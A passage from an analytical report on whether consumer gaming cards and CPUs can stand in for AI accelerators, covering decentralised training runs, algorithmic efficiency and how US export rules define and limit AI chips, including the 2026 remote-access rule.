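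Owners can also run a larger model by keeping most of it in the PC's main memory, but it runs much more slowly. Some trillion-parameter models use only about 32 billion parameters for each token, which take up 16 GB at four bits each. Moving 16 GB to the card over PCI Express, at about 64 GB a second, takes a quarter of a second, so the model would produce about four tokens a second. The 500 GB of ordinary memory needed to hold the whole model would cost about $7,600 at the current average price of $1.90 a gigabit.

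### How far behind the frontier is a gaming card?

Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for an open-weight model that fits on a gaming card to match the best model of any kind. It collected scores for models small enough to fit on the top gaming card of the time, drew one trend line through the best of these models and another through the frontier models, and measured the average distance between the lines.

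| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 6.3 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75 per cent OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. But xAI's Grok 4, also released that July, scored 87 per cent. Gaming cards were therefore catching up quickly with a fixed level of performance, but not with the best accelerators.

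The real lag is probably longer than these figures suggest. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The results are consistent with this, since the lag is longest on LM Arena, the only measure that relies on users' preferences. Small models were also improving faster on that measure, by 125 points a year against 80 for frontier models. The table has fewer than four independent results because the combined index includes the other two tests. The estimate also assumes short texts, and its data end in August 2025, before AI agents that work for hours became common. Such agents must handle long texts and make few mistakes, which a test of separate questions hardly measures.

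Epoch AI's more recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, slightly more than in October 2025. The gap depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

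Many of these models are far too large for a gaming card. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B needs about 118 GB at 4 bits, and it is small compared with a trillion-parameter model. Gaming-card owners have to wait for developers to fit the same ability into a smaller model. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to AI engineers, Osman (2026) predicted that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a leading open-weight model. If GLM 5.2 was about four months behind the closed models, the total lag would be nearly two years. This is one practitioner's forecast, but for demanding agent work a two-year lag is more plausible than the six to twelve months Epoch AI found on question-and-answer tests.

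### A frontier training run on gaming cards

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations on RTX 5090s. Each card peaks at 210 trillion operations per second in the arithmetic that training uses most, and might sustain a quarter of that, or about 5 × 10¹³. One card would need 2 × 10¹² seconds, which is about 63,000 years. If communication between cards took no time, 100,000 cards would finish in about 7.6 months.

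Even on that generous assumption, buying enough gaming cards would currently cost more than buying enough Rubin GPUs. At $5,000 each, close to recent prices, 100,000 gaming cards would cost $500 million. About 5,300 Rubins working at the same fraction of their peak speed would finish in the same time and cost about $370 million, at an estimated $70,000 each with memory. The gaming cards would also draw up to 57 megawatts, compared with about 12 for the Rubins. At their launch price of $1,999, however, the gaming cards would cost only $200 million, so the comparison depends heavily on the shortage.

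Communication is a much bigger problem. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the system stores corrections and running averages as well as the parameters themselves. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 terabytes, or the memory of 500 gaming cards. The 100,000 cards could hold at most 200 copies of the model, each processing different text. After every step, the copies have to combine their corrections.

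The corrections for a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes as 16-bit numbers. Sending them once takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good home connection. It takes about one second at 1.8 terabytes per second, the nominal speed of the links on Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needed about 235,000 training steps. With that many steps, the exchanges in the trillion-parameter example would take about 119 years over the home connection and three days over the fast links. Epoch AI assumes a more typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second and 32-bit corrections, and calculates 5,000 years for DeepSeek-V3.

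### Sending less data

Researchers have found ways to send much less data. In DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, each copy of the model trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change. The researchers waited up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In the trillion-parameter example, exchanging every 500 steps would reduce 119 years of communication to about 87 days. Sending the changes as 4-bit numbers would reduce it to about 22 days, compared with 7.6 months of calculation.

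These savings reduce the quality of training, and the loss grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run with 10,000 copies needs

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6

times as much compute as a centralised one. Nobody has tested the method at that scale, so the figure is only an extrapolation.

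Gaming cards have a further difficulty, because DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between complete copies of the model. If a copy is spread over 500 cards, those cards have to exchange results within every step. One solution is to give each card a few of the model's layers and pass the results from card to card, as on an assembly line. This works better for larger models, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data each card sends but quadruples its calculations, so the card spends a smaller share of its time waiting.

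### What developers have trained over the internet

Developers have used these methods in real training runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to calculate the model's output and four to work out how to correct the parameters. The table estimates each run's total operations from that rule and compares them with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Epoch labels speculative.

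| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s | 8,000 times as many |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | not stated | 1,700 times as many |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 160 B200s at a time | 1,100 times as many |
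| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 nodes, mostly with consumer GPUs | 19,000 times as many |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs. They trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent an average of 70 seconds combining their results over ordinary internet links. The GPUs were therefore calculating about 94.5 per cent of the time.

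The short pauses came mainly from compression. In each block of 4,096 numbers, the software sent only the 64 largest changes. It used 2 bits for each change's value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits per block. Sending the block as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each participant saved its unsent changes and added them to the next round, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

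Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. It did slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. Training over the internet worked, but the result only roughly matched a model Meta had released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as the sort of model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

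It was also hardly a commodity machine, since its links were ordinary but its chips were specialised accelerators. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* puts the cost of taking part at about $50 an hour and says almost no one could join. Macrocosmos has a competing project, but its point about cost is fair.

Macrocosmos's own model, Orion-100B, has 100 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the company trained it on 48 older A100 GPUs in five American data centres, at about 65 per cent of the speed of centralised training. The trade site calls it the largest decentralised training run ever announced. It may be the largest by number of parameters, but it is very unlikely to be the largest by compute, because 48 A100s would need about a year to match Covenant-72B's total, even at their full rated speed of 312 trillion operations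 per second each.

The best evidence on what gaming cards can do comes from the training of a model called Pluralis-8B. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report training it for 40 days on volunteers' machines connected over the internet. They split the model into seven stages, and each machine held one. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Without pausing training, they also occasionally averaged a small fraction of the parameters across machines holding the same stage. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the model learned almost as well as a comparison model trained centrally.

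The network processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a group of H100s in a data centre. That is much better than the one-third Livermore estimated for the best commodity clusters of 2000 against purpose-built machines. But the model was small, and the network processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 360 years.

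### Can these networks grow?

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet-based training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Runs in 2026 have fallen far behind that pace. Twenty-fold growth from Consilience would have produced a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that.

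Epoch AI thinks the number of chips such projects can attract will limit them more than slow connections will. It compares them with two earlier networks, folding@home and Bitcoin. At its peak, folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about as many as 49,000 of the gaming cards in the example above could. In 100 days such a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners have installed about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same sum could pay for a data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

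Folding@home is a better guide to commodity hardware than Bitcoin because its volunteers mostly used computers they already owned, while Bitcoin miners bought specialised machines to earn money. If AI training over the internet became as profitable as Bitcoin mining, participants would probably buy accelerators, as those in Covenant-72B did. Epoch AI does not expect internet-based training to reach the frontier this decade.

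Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, suit scattered machines better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Most of the work is inference, and the machines making the attempts can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way on hundreds of machines, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines making attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the model.

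A model of that size fits on a gaming card, so commodity hardware could do much of this kind of training. A trillion-parameter model would have to be split across many cards. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor, in a centralised cluster.

### An attempt to do without GPUs

All these projects still used GPUs. In 2019 a group led by Anshumali Shrivastava at Rice University proposed training neural networks on ordinary CPUs with a program called SLIDE. If the method had worked in general, controls on AI chips would have targeted the wrong hardware. CPUs are in every server and office PC, and there is a large market for used ones.

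Much of the calculation in a neural network is wasted, and the method relied on skipping it. A common type of unit outputs zero if the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. For a given input, many units therefore contribute nothing, but a GPU calculates them all anyway. SLIDE used locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to group units with similar weights together. The program looked up which groups matched an input and calculated only the units in them. CPUs are better than GPUs at such irregular look-ups.

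The researchers tested SLIDE on Amazon-670K, a task in which a network picks the relevant products from about 670,000. A 44-core CPU trained the network 3.5 times as fast as Nvidia's V100, and later work with Intel raised that to as much as seven times. Shrivastava and colleagues founded ThirdAI, which trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on CPUs.

There were good reasons to doubt that the result would generalise. The task suited the method unusually well because only a few of the 670,000 products matter for any one example, and other kinds of network have fewer inactive units. The hashing also had to suit the data, and a later version that could learn a suitable scheme was more complicated. Nobody had shown that SLIDE worked on the largest models, which need many machines working together. The CPU system was also no cheaper than the GPU. Other researchers were slow to use SLIDE, although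 they had adopted the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in almost every area of AI within about three years.

SLIDE's premise was sound, but developers found a way to use it on accelerators. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their experts. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. Each expert performs ordinary matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs.

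This kind of model saves calculation but not memory, which is scarcer on a gaming card, because the model may use any of its experts for the next token. Epoch AI notes that these models perform worse than conventional ones with the same total number of parameters, so they are a poor choice when memory is the limit. Many leading models now do much less of the unnecessary calculation that SLIDE was designed to avoid, and this reduction has made accelerators more useful.

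### Who benefits when AI needs less computing?

Better algorithms can help commodity hardware even if they run on every kind of chip. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI hardware doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, while better image-recognition algorithms halved the operations needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Over four years, those rates would quadruple performance per dollar and cut the operations needed about 40-fold, which together would reduce the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 160-fold. This roughly matches their example of an image classifier whose training cost fell 200-fold between 2017 and 2021.

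Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year for recent frontier models. *Beyond Training* put the decline at about threefold a year on the most demanding tests. A network limited to the compute of the Pluralis-8B run would have to wait about 4.6 years at the faster rate, or 7.5 years at the slower one, before it could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Better cards or more volunteers would shorten the wait. Both figures assume that the best algorithms become public, although leading companies increasingly keep theirs secret.

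Pilz and colleagues describe three kinds of developer: one that spends huge sums to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. As algorithms improve, these developers reach a new capability in that order. By the time the individual or small group reaches it, the largest spender has usually discovered another.

If the largest spenders also increase their budgets, they pull further ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. If each operation also achieves six times as much after a year, a leading developer's effective compute grows 30-fold, while a developer limited to the same number of operations sees sixfold growth.

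The lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement hardly matters. The ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice-controlled device that obeys a fixed set of commands and gains nothing from recognising rare words. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up in such cases, unless the leaders have already secured their customers in other ways.

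Open-weight models are a much faster route because their users do not have to pay for training. The best lag the frontier by months, while models that volunteers train from scratch on gaming cards are years behind.

### When is AI good enough?

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, expects many uses of AI to reach such a ceiling. He argues that people do most jobs today and human intelligence has limits, so a model that takes over their work needs only human-level ability. He thinks open-source models will soon be good enough for this, if they aren't already. Each model needs training only once, and adapting it to a particular business is fairly cheap. Demand for GPUs to train large models from scratch would then fall.

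Black compares this with what happened to Intel. In the 1990s and early 2000s, new software kept requiring faster processors, so people were keen to buy the latest ones. Later, most people used their computers for browsing, video and email, for which their old processors were fast enough. He expects demand for AI computing to move from training to inference, and then from data centres to phones and laptops, because companies that provide AI will want to reduce their own costs.

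He agrees with Pilz and colleagues about what a ceiling would do, but they disagree, in effect, about how common ceilings are. Pilz and colleagues point to work such as financial trading and litigation, where the benefit comes from beating an opponent. In such work, a human-level system is not good enough if the other side has a better one, just as a Bitcoin-mining machine was not good enough if rivals had faster ones.

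Black's claim about open models now has some support. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for valuable work, although it attracted great attention.

But demand for data-centre computing has not fallen. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. *The Epoch Brief* found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Even if each job needs only a limited amount of intelligence, as Black argues, people may give models many more jobs. If a model can do a competent programmer's work for a few dollars,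 a company may want to run thousands of copies.

A good-enough model also doesn't have to run on its user's device. A phone with 6 GB of free memory has room for about 11 billion parameters at 4 bits, before counting the cache. A laptop can hold more, but it is idle for much of the day, while a data-centre GPU can serve other customers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. The faster online prices fall, the less a user saves by buying hardware. Some people will still prefer a local model for privacy or offline use.

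The shift to users' devices is more likely for simple, frequent tasks such as dictation and translation, which small models can already do well. Black expects developers to keep training specialised and superintelligent models, so even on his forecast, phones and laptops would take over much everyday inference while the most capable models would still come from data centres.

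## How do today's rules tell an AI chip from an ordinary one?

US export officials separate AI chips from ordinary ones mainly by arithmetic speed, which anyone can work out from a data sheet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) published the current tests in October 2023 to replace a first version from October 2022. BIS treats a chip according to its total processing performance (TPP), its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

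### Total processing performance

Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. If a chip can do this *M* trillion times a second on numbers *b* bits long, its total processing performance is

*TPP* = 2 × *M* × *b*

Data sheets normally count a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations, so 2 × *M* is the advertised number of trillions of operations per second. BIS uses the dense rate. If a chip supports numbers of several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest result.

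Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts for half as much, so the TPP is the same. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card from 2022 to 2025, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,300. Both chips exceed the main limit of 4,800.

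The RTX 4090 reaches 330 trillion operations per second only with 16-bit running totals. Like the RTX 5090, it runs at half that speed with the 32-bit totals used in training, which would give a TPP of about 2,600. BIS counts the higher figure, so the restriction that makes the card worse for training doesn't keep it below the limit.

### Density and the data-centre test

A limit on single chips has the same weakness as a limit on single computers, because a buyer can link several smaller ones. BIS added performance density to make this harder. It is the TPP divided by *A*, the area in square millimetres of the chip's silicon, leaving out any made with older types of transistor:

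*PD* = *TPP*/*A*

An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of only about 3,960, but BIS would still control it because its density would be the same. The rule doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, so it would not apply if Nvidia cut the H100 into ten pieces, each of which would fall just under that threshold.

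These are the limits for sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo:

| Kind of chip | TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| For data centres | 4,800 or more | any | Licence |
| For data centres | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| For data centres | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice |
| For data centres | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice |
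| Not for data centres | 4,800 or more | any | Advance notice |

"Advance notice" refers to an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which the exporter tells BIS about a planned sale 25 days ahead. BIS can still require a licence. Chips that meet none of these descriptions need neither a licence nor notice under the tests.

### Why a gaming card crossed the line

The RTX 4090 already exceeded 4,800 when it went on sale, a year before the rule changed in October 2023. The 2022 version applied only to chips that also had an interconnect of at least 600 gigabytes a second, and the RTX 4090 had only PCI Express, which carries about a tenth of that.

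The 2022 test therefore separated gaming cards from accelerators cleanly, using the largest difference between them. But Nvidia easily got round it by cutting the interconnect speed of its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling them in China as the A800 and H800. Their speed on AI calculations was unchanged, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. BIS dropped the interconnect condition to stop these sales, but a gaming card also exceeded the remaining speed limit.

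Nvidia then designed products to fit the new limits. CSET lists the H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090D among the chips Nvidia made for China by disabling parts of existing designs. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds to apply the 2023 tests to some of these chips and to the original products.

| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | data centres | 15,800 | 19.4 | Licence |
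| H20 | data centres | 2,368 | 2.9 | None |
| L20 | data centres | 1,912 | 3.1 | None |
| RTX 4090 | games | 5,285 | 8.7 | Advance notice |
| RTX 4090D | games | about 4,700 | 7.7 | None |
| RTX 5090 | games | 6,704 | 8.9 | Advance notice |
| RTX 5090D | games | 4,750 | 6.3 | None |

On TPP, the H20 is just below the 2,400 limit, and the two gaming cards with a D in their names are just below 4,800. The L20 is just below the density limit of 3.2. After 2023 Nvidia adjusted its products to fit the limits, whereas in the 1990s officials had changed the limits to suit the machines that manufacturers planned to sell.

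Whether the RTX 4090D needs a licence also depends on the data-centre test. Its density of 7.7 is well above 5.92, so it would need one if Nvidia sold it for servers. Nvidia banned the use of GeForce drivers in data centres years before the chip controls, and that ban now helps it argue that it doesn't market these cards for data centres.

TPP doesn't count memory. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but its memory was larger and faster, and memory matters more than calculation speed when a trained model is producing text. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. The new memory limit was reportedly 1.4 terabytes a second. Although the policy was aimed at data centres, it led Nvidia to introduce a second version of the RTX 5090D gaming card for China that August. The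 new version had the same calculation speed, but 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a bandwidth of 1.34 terabytes a second instead of 1.79.

Cards that comply with the rules have become a significant source of computing power for Chinese AI companies. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, described China's two routes to Nvidia hardware as buying these cards and renting chips abroad, and reported that supply through both was running short.

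### Can anyone draw the line precisely?

When BIS issued the 2023 rule, it asked for advice on how to define a data-centre chip. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied that distinguishing such chips from consumer ones is "to some extent intractable".

The RTX 5090 uses the same chip as a professional card that Nvidia sells in workstation and server editions. An official who examined only the chip could not tell which customers Nvidia meant it for.

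The CNAS researchers also worried about what people can do with consumer chips. They wrote that training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands or tens of thousands of controlled chips, which makes enforcement fairly manageable. But BIS also wants to hold back narrower military uses, such as recognising targets. Models for tasks like classifying images, predicting protein sequences or steering robots needed only tens to hundreds of controlled chips, and developers could train them on gaming cards at reasonable cost. The researchers thought smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips a year into China by 2025, so a buyer who needed a hundred would probably find them.

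A good definition would solve only the first problem. If a hundred gaming cards are enough for a dangerous task, a rule that covers only data-centre chips won't prevent it, however well officials define them. The distinction works best for the largest general-purpose models, where gaming cards are a poor substitute for data-centre chips.

CSET checked more than 900 chips against the rules and found a different weakness. The rules appeared to cover some CPUs, which BIS probably had not meant to control, since it left CPUs out of its list of targeted chip types. CPU designers have been adding circuits that multiply matrices, so that servers can run AI models without a separate accelerator. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1, which CSET counted as a CPU, appeared to need a full licence for China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need advance notice.

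CPU makers rarely publish the speed that the TPP formula requires, so CSET calculated it from the number of operations each core can perform per clock cycle, the number of cores and the clock speed. Each core of a recent Xeon can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. For Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, which has 64 cores and runs at 2.9 GHz when all of them are busy, this gives

*TPP* = 2,048 × 64 × 2.9/1,000 × 8 ≈ 3,040

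Its silicon covers about 1,530 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.0 and the exporter has to give notice. But at the chip's guaranteed base speed of 1.9 GHz, the TPP is just under 2,000 and the density about 1.3, and the exporter has to do nothing. CSET pointed out that BIS had not said which clock speed to use. By the same method, the 128-core Xeon 6980P, which Intel launched in 2024, has a TPP of about 6,700 at its all-core speed of 3.2 GHz, the same as an RTX 5090. Because the Xeon is a data-centre chip, it would need a full licence.

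CPUs still lag far behind accelerators. Nvidia's Rubin performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 140,000, about 20 times that of the Xeon 6980P. TPP is also calculated as if data always arrived in time, and very few CPUs have the high-bandwidth memory that helps it do so. The limit of 4,800 has not changed since 2022, while chips of every kind have become faster, so more ordinary chips now exceed it, which the rule treats as evidence that they are AI chips.

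BIS could exempt CPUs, but CSET warned that China would then have more chips for running AI models and could reserve its accelerators for training. If BIS keeps controlling CPUs, Intel and AMD will probably disable the matrix circuits in the versions they sell in China. Intel did something similar with its 2021 PC processors, switching off one set of instructions first through software and later by physically altering the chips. Chinese customers might also turn to Chinese CPUs in case the controls spread further. That would be expensive for Intel, which earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China.

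Chip factories have an even harder task than exporters, because they see a chip's design file but not its marketing. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires a factory to presume that any advanced logic chip is a data-centre AI chip. The factory can drop that presumption if, for example, a designer that BIS trusts certifies otherwise, or a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The RTX 4090's chip has about 76 billion, so a gaming chip of that size from an unknown designer would count as an AI chip. This rule is simpler to enforce than a precise definition, but it treats many ordinary chips as AI chips until someone vouches for them.

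### January 2026: a higher limit for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on selling somewhat older accelerators in China. The bureau had previously presumed it would deny licences for these sales. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000, has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

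BIS named two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has a higher memory bandwidth, 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Officials evidently set the TPP limit just above a particular product, as their predecessors had done with Intel servers. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs have a TPP of around 40,000, well above the limit.

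Two of the conditions were more original. One limits the combined TPP of a product's exports to China to half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, China could receive at most 200,000. The other requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment and confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and amount of built-in memory. This makes it harder for a seller to understate a chip's speed. It also means that memory and interconnect are assessed again, although only TPP and memory bandwidth have a fixed limit.

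The easier policy applied only to sales within China and Macau. BIS still presumed it would deny licence applications for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. Under these rules, a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore, although it did not need a licence to rent them in Singapore.

### November 2026: counting the whole data centre

That gap existed because BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. So a Chinese company that could not import an accelerator could rent time on one in Malaysia.

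This became a political scandal in mid-November 2026. Singapore's Megaspeed International, which supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The new rule followed within days.

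The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS will decide these applications case by case. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

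Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the limit as an aggregate TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across "linked data centers". These are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that would reach the limit.

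| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,704 | about 1,790 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (data centre) | about 40,000 | about 300 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | about 86 |

One NVL72 rack of 72 Rubin GPUs comes to about 10 million, so a second rack would exceed the limit. Together, 760 H100s can perform at most about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second. At 30 per cent of that speed, they would need 14 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. In one year they could perform about 7 × 10²⁴, around 15 times as many as the Covenant-72B run used. Without a licence, one site therefore could not train a frontier model, but it could train smaller models and run a good deal of inference. At 4 bits per parameter, 86 Rubins could hold about 40 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

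BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. These systems can run on the same accelerators as language models, so applying the exemption requires knowing what the chips are computing, which a data sheet does not show.

The rule also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporters report the shipments. BIS also tightened the presumption for chip factories, so designers from certain countries have fewer ways to show that their product is not an AI chip.

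A week after the rule took effect, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that server makers including Dell and Supermicro had been told to suspend shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. The limit may still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for the industry to raise.

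The Bureau of Industry and Security had tried to limit totals once before. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have limited most countries to a combined TPP of 790 million each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that the framework covered mainstream products for consumers as well as data centres. The government never enforced the framework, and the November rule formally rescinded it.

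### What has changed since the 1990s

Like MTOPS, the 1990s measure for whole computers, TPP starts from a theoretical peak speed that real programs rarely reach and gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. Under MTOPS, an 8-bit operation counted for about 83 per cent as much as a 16-bit one, so a designer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and doubled the speed would have raised a chip's rating by two-thirds. The same change leaves the TPP rating unchanged, which suits AI chips because their makers have gained much of their speed by using shorter numbers.

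More importantly, BIS now counts linked machines together. The 1990s limits applied to single computers, so clusters escaped them. Under the November rule, 760 H100s reach the limit whether they share a rack or sit in several linked buildings. The rule also continues to apply to the chips after they are sold, whereas the old controls did little to restrict a computer after delivery.

A limit on the total also becomes outdated differently. Ordinary gaming cards and CPUs are already passing the 4,800 limit, as PCs passed the limits of the 1990s, but no PC will come near 12 million for decades. As accelerators improve, fewer will be needed to reach the total, so faster chips will not make this limit obsolete as they did the earlier ones. But better algorithms will let developers do more with the same 12 million. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, about two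 and a half years from now a one-year run within the limit could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

The aggregate limit still depends on the definition of an AI chip, because it applies only to chips that meet the single-chip tests and to computers containing them. A hall with 10,000 RTX 5090Ds would have an aggregate TPP of 47.5 million, four times the limit, but BIS does not control the card because its TPP is below 4,800 and Nvidia doesn't sell it for data centres. Poor links between the cards would make the hall unsuitable for training a frontier model, though it could run smaller models for many users. If more ordinary chips became good enough for AI, the limit would become ineffective unless BIS counted them too.

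A customer could also rent slightly less than the limit from each of ten unconnected operators and have the use of about 7,500 H100s in total. The definition seems to describe networks that operators build, so it is not obvious whether those sites become "linked" when the customer's own software trains one model across them. Covenant-72B's participants trained it over ordinary internet connections and lost little time to them. That model was small by frontier standards, but the cluster problem of the 1990s could return with data centres in place of PCs.

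Enforcement depends on what exporters know about their customers. A Chinese company can rent computing power through a foreign intermediary, and the exporter is liable only if it knew, or had good reason to know, where that computing power would go. BIS expects careful ownership checks and threatens countries that tolerate evasion. An inspector in Malaysia can confirm that every accelerator is in place but cannot tell from that who is using it.

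## Which forms of compute governance would survive if the distinction faded?

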